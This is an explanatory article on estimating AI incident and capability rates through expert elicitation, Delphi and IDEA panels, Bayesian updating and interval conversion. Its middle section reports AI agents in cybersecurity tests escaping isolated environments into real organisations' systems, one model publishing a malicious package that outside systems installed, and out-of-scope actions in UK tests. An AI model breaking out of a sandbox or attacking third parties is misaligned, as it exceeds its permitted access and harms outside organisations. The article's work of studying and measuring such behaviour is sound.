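# Expert Elicitation of AI Incident and Capability Rates Without a Base Rate

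## What can be said about a rate when no events have been counted?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities, with a stated uncertainty, from people who know the subject. Risk analysts use it when they need a number that nobody has measured. Several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for a 1990 study of five American nuclear plants, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026) recount in *Scalable Delphi*. Climate scientists have also used expert panels to estimate how much the ice sheets will add to sea level. The best-known version of elicitation is the Delphi method, which collects anonymous estimates over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s.

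Researchers have recently used expert elicitation to estimate how often AI systems will cause serious incidents, or how much a language model raises a criminal's chance of breaking into a network. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask specialists for the missing quantities because data on harm directly attributable to AI are scarce.

The experts lack a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of an airline's last 1,000 flights arrived more than three hours late, the airline's base rate is 3%, and a passenger who knows nothing else would do well to start from that figure. But the passenger may also be flying in January, into Chicago, on an old aircraft. Each of those sets of flights has its own base rate, and the records don't show which one to use.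 This reference class problem is usually minor for airlines, but for AI incidents the candidate rates can differ by a factor of millions.

An incident rate is the number of harmful AI events of a defined kind per unit of exposure, such as a year or a million uses. A capability rate is how often an AI system, or a person using one, succeeds at a defined task under stated conditions.

When someone estimates an AI incident or capability rate without having counted any events, we usually decide whether to trust their figures by checking their calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches results. If they are well calibrated, events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and their 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time. This check requires outcomes, which some quantities don't have.

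### Counts, forecasts and conditional rates

We can measure some rates by counting, without a panel of experts. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and an AI system's success rate on it is the number of tasks it solves divided by the number it tries. In CyberGym, one of the benchmarks that Lorenz and Fritz use, AI agents try to produce working demonstrations of 1,507 software vulnerabilities.

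Companies now also publish counts from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks without human help in March and 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

A counted rate like this has a definite denominator but still needs careful reading. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that the bands rest on estimates of human effort. Success also varied widely by job, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At those rates, if researchers delegate monitoring and serving code in equal parts, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If the researchers then shift to four monitoring jobs for every one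 of serving code, the overall rate rises to 68% even though no agent has improved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Benchmarks have a related weakness. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favour clear-cut tasks which a machine can mark as right or wrong, so a high score may not carry over to messier work.

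Other quantities concern a future event that people will eventually observe. For example, the answer to "Will a cyberattack close a hospital in this region for a week before the end of 2027?" will be known by the start of 2028. That one outcome is little help in judging whether 5% or 15% was the better forecast, but researchers can learn a lot about a person's calibration from a few hundred such forecasts.

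There are also conditional quantities that nobody will ever observe, such as the probability that an attacker of a given skill, with access to a given model, gets into a network with given defences. Lorenz and Fritz describe this as a rate over a space of assumptions. Changing an assumption creates a new rate to estimate, and there is no date by which any of these estimates can be checked. If one such attacker gets in next year, that would be expected at a rate of 90% and unsurprising at 30%, so it would do little to show which estimate was better. Researchers could measure a capability rate for volunteers in laboratory trials, but applying it to criminals with money at stake would still take judgement.

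Dividing the number of incidents companies report by the amount of AI use seems like it should give an incident rate. An unusually well-documented case from the summer of 2026 offers a way to test this.

### Seven runs in search of a denominator

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests of its Claude models and published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, a model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

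All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in the prompt that there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a misconfiguration. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, a single run from January that the first search had missed. It also widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude. The wider search found no further case of similar severity.

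The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in its own tests, which put seven models through simulated networks over 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards off. By subtraction, the other six models had one such run in 79.

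Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation and recorded how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. One can calculate several ratios from these numbers.

| Reference class | Runs with a break-in, or a harmful or out-of-scope action | Size of class | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the September search | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
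| Test runs where internet access was possible, July count | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| UK test, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| UK test, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Simulated replication, Mythos 5 only | 123 | 150 | 4 in 5 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the rows count slightly different kinds of events, and none gives the definitive rate at which AI agents attack outsiders.

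The 141,006 runs are a usable denominator for one narrow rate, the share of Anthropic test runs where the model might have got online that ended in a known break-in. For most other purposes they are the wrong class. Estimating how Claude behaves when it can reach real systems would require the number of runs in which the connection was open, not just possible. Seven break-ins would be a rate of 3.5% if there were 200 such runs, and 0.035% if there were 20,000. Applying any of these rates to ordinary customers is harder still, because the test models ran without the safeguards that ship with released ones, and Anthropic does not know how often the triggering conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in deployment.

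The incident count in the numerator is also unreliable. Of the three organisations in the July report, Anthropic had reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Before that, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A company that searched less would have reported fewer incidents and looked safer.

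The events are also few and closely related. All four incidents came from evaluations that the same outside partner built, so they are closer to one faulty setup seen four times than to four independent samples of AI use worldwide.

### The arithmetic of zero

For the gravest AI harms, the count is even smaller, and often zero. A count of zero still carries some information. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks, and a simple formula gives the size of such a bound.

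Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of producing the event. The chance of seeing no events is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with seeing none, called the 95% upper bound, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after a hundred trials with no events, and about 0.3% after a thousand.

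The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate might be anywhere below it, including very near zero.

The rule of three also shows how much exposure a strong safety claim needs. American aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a model of a clear risk threshold, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. To support that by counting alone, an operator would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

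The rule depends on assumptions that AI data often violate. An analyst in June 2026 who knew of Anthropic's 141,006 runs and had heard of no break-ins would have calculated an upper bound of one in 47,000 from the rule of three. The search in July found a rate twice as high in the same runs. The bound was too low because the rule's assumptions were not met. The analyst knew only that nobody had reported a break-in, which is weaker evidence than knowing that none occurred, and four of the six bad runs were repeats of a single exercise, so the trials were not independent. Sometimes *n* is also missing. Anthropic wrote in August that it had found no case in recent internal evaluations of a model breaking the boundary of its own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did not give the number of runs, so no bound can be calculated.

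Rates of rare disasters are usually expressed per year rather than per trial, and the same reasoning then gives a bound of 3/*T* after *T* event-free years. Two event-free years are therefore compatible with any rate up to 1.5 events a year. Calculating this bound doesn't require an expert panel. Experts add their prior beliefs, and a standard Bayesian method shows how to combine such a belief with a short record.

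Let λ be the unknown number of events per year, and suppose events arrive independently at that rate, so that the count follows a Poisson distribution. An expert's belief about λ before seeing the record can take the form of a gamma distribution, written Gamma(*a*, *b*), whose mean is *a*/*b*. It helps to think of *b* as years of imaginary experience and *a* as the number of events in them. The gamma density is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ). The likelihood of observing *x* events in *T* years is proportional to λ^*x* e^(−*T*λ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *T* in place of *b*, and so the updated mean is

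(*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *T*).

The real events and the real years just join the imaginary ones.

Suppose one expert's prior for the annual event rate is Gamma(1, 10), with a mean of 0.10 (one event a decade), and another's is Gamma(1, 100), with a mean of 0.010 (one a century). After two years without an event, the means fall to 1/12 (about 0.083) and 1/102 (about 0.0098), so both estimates still mostly reflect the experts' priors. The gap between them has narrowed only from a factor of 10 to a factor of 8.5, and it would take 80 event-free years in total to narrow it to a factor of two.

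How firmly an expert holds the belief matters as much as its mean. Gamma(0.1, 1) also has a mean of 0.10, but it represents only one imaginary year of observation, so after two quiet years its mean drops to 0.033. A panel that collects only best guesses therefore can't do the update.

As long as no events occur, the record does little to show which of the first two experts to believe. The chance of two event-free years is 83% under Gamma(1, 10) and 98% under Gamma(1, 100), so an event-free record favours the less worried expert by a ratio of less than 1.2 to 1. A single event would be much stronger evidence. The chance of exactly one event in two years is 13.9% under the first distribution and 1.9% under the second, a ratio of about 7 to 1 in favour of the more worried expert. It is therefore hard to settle the disagreement by waiting, because telling the experts apart would require the disaster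 to happen.

### When the system has changed

All of this assumes that λ is constant and that each past year is representative of the next, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong for AI.

In the UK test, the six models other than Mythos 5 had one bad run in 79. A tester who had seen only those runs and used their rate for AI agents in general would have expected about half a bad run in 43 runs of Mythos 5, but there were nine. Even if none of the 79 runs had been bad, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3.8%, well below the 21% rate for Mythos 5.

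Replaying a single moment with different models shows the same gap more clearly, because only the model changes. Kumari describes one such test in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Starting from the same point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on a real software project in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

There is also no smooth trend to extrapolate from earlier models. In Anthropic's simulated replication, four earlier Claude models took severely harmful actions in 21 to 39% of runs. Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that these absolute rates are probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The differences between models are more trustworthy, and a forecaster who had seen only the first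 four would have had no good reason to predict either 82% or 12%.

A rate can change just as much without a new model. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company's website, the model went on to engage the site in about 69% of replays. Adding a banner that forbade access cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic changed similar conditions after the summer's incidents. It now wants prompts to state what is out of bounds, and it has installed monitors that block escape attempts as they happen. An autumn without incidents under these conditions is evidence about the rate with the changes in place, but little evidence about the rate before them or at a company that made no such changes.

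Analysts can allow for this by discounting the past years, adding *wT* to the formula instead of *T*. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and represents how much the old exposure resembles the new. With *w* at one quarter, two event-free years count as six months, and the expert who began at 0.10 ends at 0.095 instead of 0.083. With *w* at zero, the expert's estimate stays at 0.10. Someone also has to judge *w*, because it depends on how far the next system will behave like the last ones, which can't be calculated from the record of events.

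## How does an anonymous panel with repeated rounds work, and do the rounds help?

Norman Dalkey, one of the RAND researchers behind the Delphi method, distrusted both relying on a single adviser and having a committee talk until it agreed. Dalkey (1967) pointed out in *Delphi* that equally competent people often give different answers, so an organisation that consults only one of them never learns how far the others would have disagreed. In a committee, the member who talks most tends to sway the group, and psychologists had found no significant link between such influence and knowledge of the subject. Committees also produce a lot of irrelevant talk and reward compromise.

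Delphi has three features meant to counter these problems. Panellists answer a questionnaire privately and nobody learns who gave which answer, so a talkative or senior member has no extra influence. The organisers summarise the answers between rounds, which filters out much of the irrelevant material. The panel's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the final estimates, so panellists don't have to agree. Dalkey regarded a spread of opinion in the last round as normal.

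In an early application, which RAND completed in 1951, Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360. The ratio of the largest answer to the smallest fell from 100 to just over 2. RAND kept the study secret for about a decade. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described it publicly and presented the method as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

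Nobody has been able to check the result, because the war that would have tested it never happened. Dalkey acknowledged that for questions of this kind, one can report only that opinions converge. The panel also produced a useful model of the bombing campaign, which the experts sketched while explaining their numbers and analysts later filled in.

### A panel, step by step

We can learn more from a panel whose answers are later checked. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes one held in 2016 about the Great Barrier Reef. The panel answered 14 questions about the coming months, such as how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C and how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count on a particular reef. It followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), a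 modified Delphi.

The first step is to word the questions precisely, because panellists who interpret a question differently will seem to disagree about the world. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) gives the example of a 1940 survey in which 96% of respondents said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% did when the question specified that this meant letting radicals hold meetings. "How many incidents will AI companies report next year?" is also ambiguous. A panellist who counts every break-in separately will give a higher number than one who counts the companies affected, as Anthropic did in July, even if both expect the same events.

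Hemming and colleagues had the agencies that collect the reef data review the questions, but two of the 14 still turned out to be ambiguous. The researchers also left out past figures unless a question was unclear without them, because people tend to give estimates close to any number they have just seen.

Rowe and Wright advise asking for frequencies where possible, because people who think about a single case tend to overrate its chances. In a survey they cite, 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although the survival rate for new businesses is as low as 33%. An entrepreneur who first estimates how many new businesses in a hundred survive may give a more sober answer. This advice would help most when no reference class is obvious, perhaps because the event is truly unique. But Rowe and Wright concede that the only option then is a subjective probability,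 with the overconfidence that can come with it.

The organisers then choose the panel. In the reef study, eminence was a poor guide to accuracy. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people and got first-round answers from 76, including fisheries managers, epidemiologists and biosecurity experts as well as marine ecologists. Accuracy had no important correlation with years of experience or self-rated knowledge, and the most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the typical woman's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the typical man's. Inviting a broad panel makes organisers less likely to mistake status for knowledge, or to end up with people who share the same blind spot. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 people from different specialities.

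After a briefing by teleconference, the reef participants had two weeks to answer alone. For each question they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lay between the extremes. This format was meant to reduce overconfidence. Answering alone keeps the first speaker's number from becoming everyone's starting point. It also gives the organisers a record of what people thought before they heard from one another, which they need to judge whether the later rounds helped.

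The organisers divided the 76 participants at random into eight groups. Each group received a chart of its members' answers without names, along with the group average and everyone's comments. Members could see if their own answers were far from the rest, but they couldn't tell whether a particular answer came from a professor or a student. For ten days, members sent comments and questions to a facilitator, who circulated them daily.

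Comments on the starfish question show how this exchange can help participants correct mistakes and share evidence. The question asked for the average number of starfish that surveyors would see per two-minute tow behind a boat. One participant had written 60, apparently thinking of the percentage of coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6. Another had thought the reef was closer to Innisfail than to Townsville, and lowered their estimate to 4 after checking. A third pointed out that the previous year's count was 0.05 and argued that it would probably rise, but no more than tenfold. The surveyors found an average of 0.14.

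Everyone then answered again in private, which let them change their minds without embarrassment. Of the 58 people who completed this round, 45 changed at least one answer.

Finally, the organisers averaged each group's answers, giving every member equal weight. Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights because organisers rarely know in advance who is best, although some methods weight experts by their results on test questions. But a single blunder can distort a plain mean. If eight people answer 0.2 and a ninth answers 60, the mean is 6.8 while the median is 0.2. If the ninth person corrects the 60 to 0.6, the mean falls to 0.24.

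### Discussion with and without agreement

In classic Delphi, the panellists never speak to one another. Those whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group explain their answers in writing, others write replies, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing. The IDEA protocol has only two rounds of estimates, with a discussion between them. Panellists use the discussion to settle what the question means and cross-examine each other's evidence, but they don't have to agree on an estimate.

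Hemming and colleagues criticise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Union for Conservation of Nature for wanting consensus from expert groups while giving little or no advice on how to reach it. Rowe and Wright call it a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts.

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts write down their own judgements and then discuss them with a trained facilitator. The group then agrees on a single probability distribution that an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion could reasonably hold. Members can accept this distribution without giving up their own views. The organisers don't have to choose a formula for averaging the judgements, but they depend heavily on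 the facilitator to keep forceful members from setting the result.

It isn't clear that panellists who talk give better answers than panellists who write. Rowe and Wright list studies that compared Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which people talk between private estimates, much as they do in IDEA. The talking groups were more accurate in two studies, three found no notable difference, and one favoured Delphi.

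In the summer of 1967, Dalkey had ten graduate students answer 20 factual questions. They answered half of the questions by questionnaire and half in a structured discussion that ended in a consensus. The questionnaire answers were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Dalkey concluded that the median of some quick anonymous guesses at the start of each discussion would have been more accurate than the consensus. In later experiments, Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that face-to-face discussion more often made group estimates worse, while anonymous feedback more often improved them.

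### Whether later rounds come closer to the truth

RAND also published one of Delphi's harshest critics. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman called the conventional version unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright later reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Compared with simple averages, taken either from people who had never interacted or from the panel's own first round, Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

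Only the second comparison bears on the rounds, and its score of 12 to two overstates the evidence. Only five of the 12 studies found a significant gain, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The last two found that it helped only under certain conditions. In one, later rounds improved estimates of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. In the other, panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Neither result is encouraging for estimating whether an unprecedented AI disaster will occur, since this is a question of whether, not when, and few people have expertise in it.

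In one of the two unfavourable studies, Delphi panels did worse than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items. In the other, they lost accuracy over the rounds on three of four. Many of the experiments, both favourable and unfavourable, used students instead of experts and gave them averages without any arguments.

Even a real gain between rounds doesn't show that the feedback caused it, because people may think harder when they answer a question a second time. Dalkey describes an experiment that tested this by having one group answer 20 factual questions, receive feedback on the group's answers and answer again. A control group of 11 people also answered twice, but with no feedback or reminder of their own first answers. On all but two questions the control group converged about as much as the other, and its second answers were just as accurate, so most of what looked like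 learning from the group was probably the result of rethinking.

Rowe and Wright had run a more informative comparison in 1996. Between rounds, some participants saw only the group's average forecasts, some saw only other people's reasons, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons improved the most. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. The others made larger changes, which tended not to improve accuracy.

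The Great Barrier Reef study also scored estimates from before and after participants discussed their reasons, though it had no control group. Hemming and colleagues could score only 13 of the 14 questions because the authorities changed how they collected data on stranded turtles. To compare questions with different units, they rescaled the best estimates for each question so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. If *x* is the true value on this scale and *b* is an estimate, the error on a question is the absolute value of log₁₀((*x* + 1)/(*b* + 1)), and the score is the average error across questions. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible error on one question is about 0.3.

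| Whose best estimates | Median error before discussion | Median error after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individual participants | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Groups of five to nine | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| All 58 participants pooled (a single score) | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging reduced the error more than discussion did. Pooling the first answers, before any discussion, cut the typical error from 0.042 to 0.031, and the second round cut it to 0.027. If the truth lay at the bottom of the range of answers, these three errors would be misses of about 10%, 7% and 6% of that range. Six of the eight groups improved and two got slightly worse. The groups' 80% intervals also contained the truth 77% of the time instead of 69%, a difference of one event out of 13, without becoming wider.

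The individual changes look less impressive. When participants revised a best estimate, they typically moved closer to the truth 67% of the time, but the group averages moved closer only 52% of the time. Total error can still fall if the changes for the better are larger than the changes for the worse, and some of the improvements were very large. On the starfish question, two participants cut their error by more than 20 starfish per tow. Hemming and colleagues usually attributed such large improvements to clearing up ambiguous wording.

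Their scale also makes some errors look small. Someone first answered 60 to the starfish question, so its range was at least that wide. An estimate of 1, seven times the true figure, therefore counted as an error of only about 0.006.

### Why convergence is not accuracy

A panellist who sees the group's answers may realise that he or she misread the question, as the participant who wrote 60 did. Correcting this kind of mistake has almost no downside and takes no special insight into the future. The panellist may also learn a fact or an argument, such as the previous year's starfish count, but that helps only if someone on the panel knows something the others don't. In one of the tied studies in the 1999 review, all the panellists had the same information, so they had nothing to pass on.

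A panellist may instead move towards the majority because it is the majority, which is easy to mistake for progress. There was little sign of this in the reef study, where the typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates.

Suppose five panellists estimate how often an AI system will succeed at some task, and answer 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30%. The mean is 10%. After seeing it, each panellist moves 80% of the way towards it, so the new answers are 8.4%, 8.8%, 9.2%, 9.6% and 14%. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 28 percentage points to 5.6, but the mean is still 10%.

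If each panellist moves their estimate *x* a fraction *α* of the way towards the panel's mean *m*, the new estimate is (1 − *α*)*x* + *αm*. The mean stays at *m*, and the spread shrinks to 1 − *α* times what it was. This holds for any set of estimates and doesn't depend on the true value, so the panel converges by the same amount whether its mean is right or wrong.

If the true success rate in the example is 3%, four of the five panellists have moved away from it. But the average squared error across all five, in squared percentage points, falls from 153 to 53, because the person who said 30% has moved much closer. A researcher who scored the panellists individually could report that the round had helped, even though the panel's answer had not changed.

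Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that when a panel's estimates started far apart, in most cases they moved closer together with each round. The estimates don't always become more accurate, though. In the 1967 experiment with ten students, the questionnaire groups were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth. Dalkey thought the students might have been tired, or might have run out of useful information by the second round, after which their answers drifted. In other experiments accuracy peaked in the third or fourth round, and Rowe and Wright suggest that three rounds are generally enough.

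An organiser who will later see the true value can score each round and stop where accuracy stops improving. For a quantity that nobody will ever observe, like the number of bombs in the RAND study, the organiser can judge the rounds only by the panellists' reasons for changing their estimates. If a panel reports a narrower range without those reasons, readers can't tell whether its members learned something or just moved their estimates closer together.

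## What do the experts' intervals mean, and how are they combined?

Panels usually report a range along with their best estimate, but three kinds of range can look alike. Suppose 25 security specialists estimate the chance that a criminal using a certain AI model will break into a small company's network. One of them answers 4% and thinks anything from 1% to 10% is plausible. The 1% to 10% range is an expert's interval, which expresses one person's uncertainty about the true rate.

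The experts' best guesses also differ. Say they average 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. This standard deviation measures how much the experts disagree, not how unsure each one is, so it can be small even when every expert is very unsure.

The confidence interval of the panel mean is a range for the average answer that a very large number of similar specialists would give. If *n* experts' answers have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *m* ± 2*s*/√*n*. For the 25 specialists, it runs from 6.8% to 13.2%. With 400 specialists who disagree just as much, it would run from 9.2% to 10.8%. The organisers would then know the average opinion of specialists very precisely, but they would know hardly any more about criminals.

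Each best guess equals *θ* + *b* + *e*, where *θ* is the true rate, *b* is an error that all the specialists share, and *e* is an individual error with standard deviation *σ*. Averaging *n* guesses shrinks the individual errors but not *b*, so the panel's expected squared error is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. If the true rate is 3%, then *b* is about 7 points. Going from 25 specialists to 400 cuts the typical error only from 7.2 points to 7.0, although the confidence interval shrinks by three quarters. *b* can't be estimated from the guesses alone, because adding the same amount to every guess doesn't change how far apart they are.

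### Why experts' intervals are too narrow

An expert's interval is the only one of these ranges about the true value, but experts tend to make it too narrow. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, describe a panel that helped the Australian Department of Defence estimate how many aircraft of a new type it would lose. The panel also answered 14 test questions with known answers. The typical expert's 90% intervals contained the true answer for five of the 14, or 36%. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the best guess, those intervals would have to be about three and a half times as wide to contain the truth 90% of the time.

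An essay that Mandelkern co-wrote suggests that people may give overly narrow ranges because they are trying to be informative, not because they are overconfident. They may prefer a narrow range that could be wrong to a wide one that is of little use. For example, a friend who promises to arrive "between six and seven" is more helpful than one who promises "between noon and midnight". Experts who answer this way may be behaving sensibly, but an analyst who takes their 90% intervals literally will still understate the uncertainty.

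The wording of the question also matters. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reviews several relevant experiments. Soll and Klayman found less overconfidence when people gave a lower and an upper limit separately than when they gave a single 80% range. Budescu and Du found that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people did better when they chose a range and then rated their confidence in it than when they had to give a range for a fixed confidence level such as 90%.

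The Great Barrier Reef panel answered a four-part question. Experts first gave the lowest and highest plausible values, so that they would think about extreme cases before settling on a number. They then gave a best guess and rated their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lay between the two limits.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies of this format. Groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). On the same bell-curve assumption, the intervals needed to be only about 30% wider to contain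 the truth 80% of the time.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies used different people and questions. Their second and third studies were a fairer test because they compared the four-part question with a three-part version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-part version did better by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

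Mandel and colleagues later tested whether the order of the questions matters, in three online experiments with 550 members of the public. Some participants gave their limits first and others gave their best guess first. The order didn't significantly affect how often the intervals contained the truth, and in eight of nine comparisons it didn't significantly affect the accuracy of the best guesses. Converted to 80% confidence, the intervals contained the truth only 62 to 67% of the time. These results count against the idea that the limits must come first. They don't show whether the fourth question helps, because both groups answered it by rating their own confidence.

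Many participants also struggled with the format. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or contradictory; for example, some best guesses fell outside the person's own range. After Mandel and colleagues added reminders about the order of the three values, the figure fell to 11%. An organiser who collects intervals by email should check for such mistakes before analysing the answers.

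Another approach divides the whole range of possible values into bins and asks the expert to assign a probability to each, adding up to 100%. For a break-in rate, the bins might be below 0.1%, 0.1 to 1%, 1 to 10%, and above 10%. In an experiment by Haran, ranges from this method contained the true value significantly more often than 90% intervals people gave directly. The method may help because people have to give the extreme values a probability, even if it is zero.

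### Converting intervals to the same confidence

Experts who choose their own confidence level produce intervals that an organiser can't compare directly. One may be 60% sure of a range and another 95% sure. The IDEA protocol, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, set out step by step, normally deals with this by stretching or shrinking each interval. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest plausible values, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* is the confidence the organiser wants, then

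lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Suppose the specialist who answered 4%, with a range of 1% to 10%, was 60% confident in that range. To convert it to a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The upper end becomes 4 + 6 × 1.5 = 13%. The lower end becomes 4 − 3 × 1.5 = −0.5%, which is impossible for a probability.

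The organiser could replace −0.5% with zero, but that would imply the expert thought the rate could be zero, when they thought 1% was about as low as it could plausibly go. The problem is that the formula works in percentage points, so it treats a fall from 4% to 1% as half the size of a rise from 4% to 10%. People often think about rare events in ratios, and in those terms the fall is larger, a factor of four compared with 2.5 for the rise.

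Working with logarithms fixes this, because equal distances on a log scale are equal ratios. The lower end becomes 4% × (1/4)^1.5 = 0.5%, and the upper end becomes 4% × (10/4)^1.5 = 15.8%. But a log scale doesn't keep values below 100%. If an expert gave a best guess of 60% and an upper limit of 85%, the upper limit would become 101%. The log-odds scale avoids both problems, because any value on it converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 4% is odds of 4 to 96, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio.

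The multiplier of 1.5 for widening a 60% interval to a 90% interval is also questionable. It is correct if every value in the range is equally likely. If the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, values far from the center are less likely, so the interval has to widen by a factor of 1.95. The American standards agency NIST uses the bell curve by default when it converts the uncertainty of physical measurements.

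| Method of converting the 60% interval to 90% | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, multiplied by 1.5 | −0.5% | 13% |
| Percentages, bell curve | −1.9% | 15.7% |
| Logarithms, multiplied by 1.5 | 0.5% | 15.8% |
| Log-odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| Log-odds, bell curve | 0.3% | 22% |

The expert gave the same four numbers in every row, so the organiser's choice of method alone moves the upper end from 13% to 22%. These methods restate the expert's interval at another confidence level but don't correct overconfidence. The further they stretch the interval, the more the result depends on the method. Hanea and Hemming, in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, list very low stated confidence among the difficulties they have met in practice. On the Australian defence panel, experts often gave their limits as whole numbers of aircraft, and stretching made some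 ranges too wide to be informative. Organisers can avoid much of this by showing experts the converted interval and letting them change it.

### Three answers and one number

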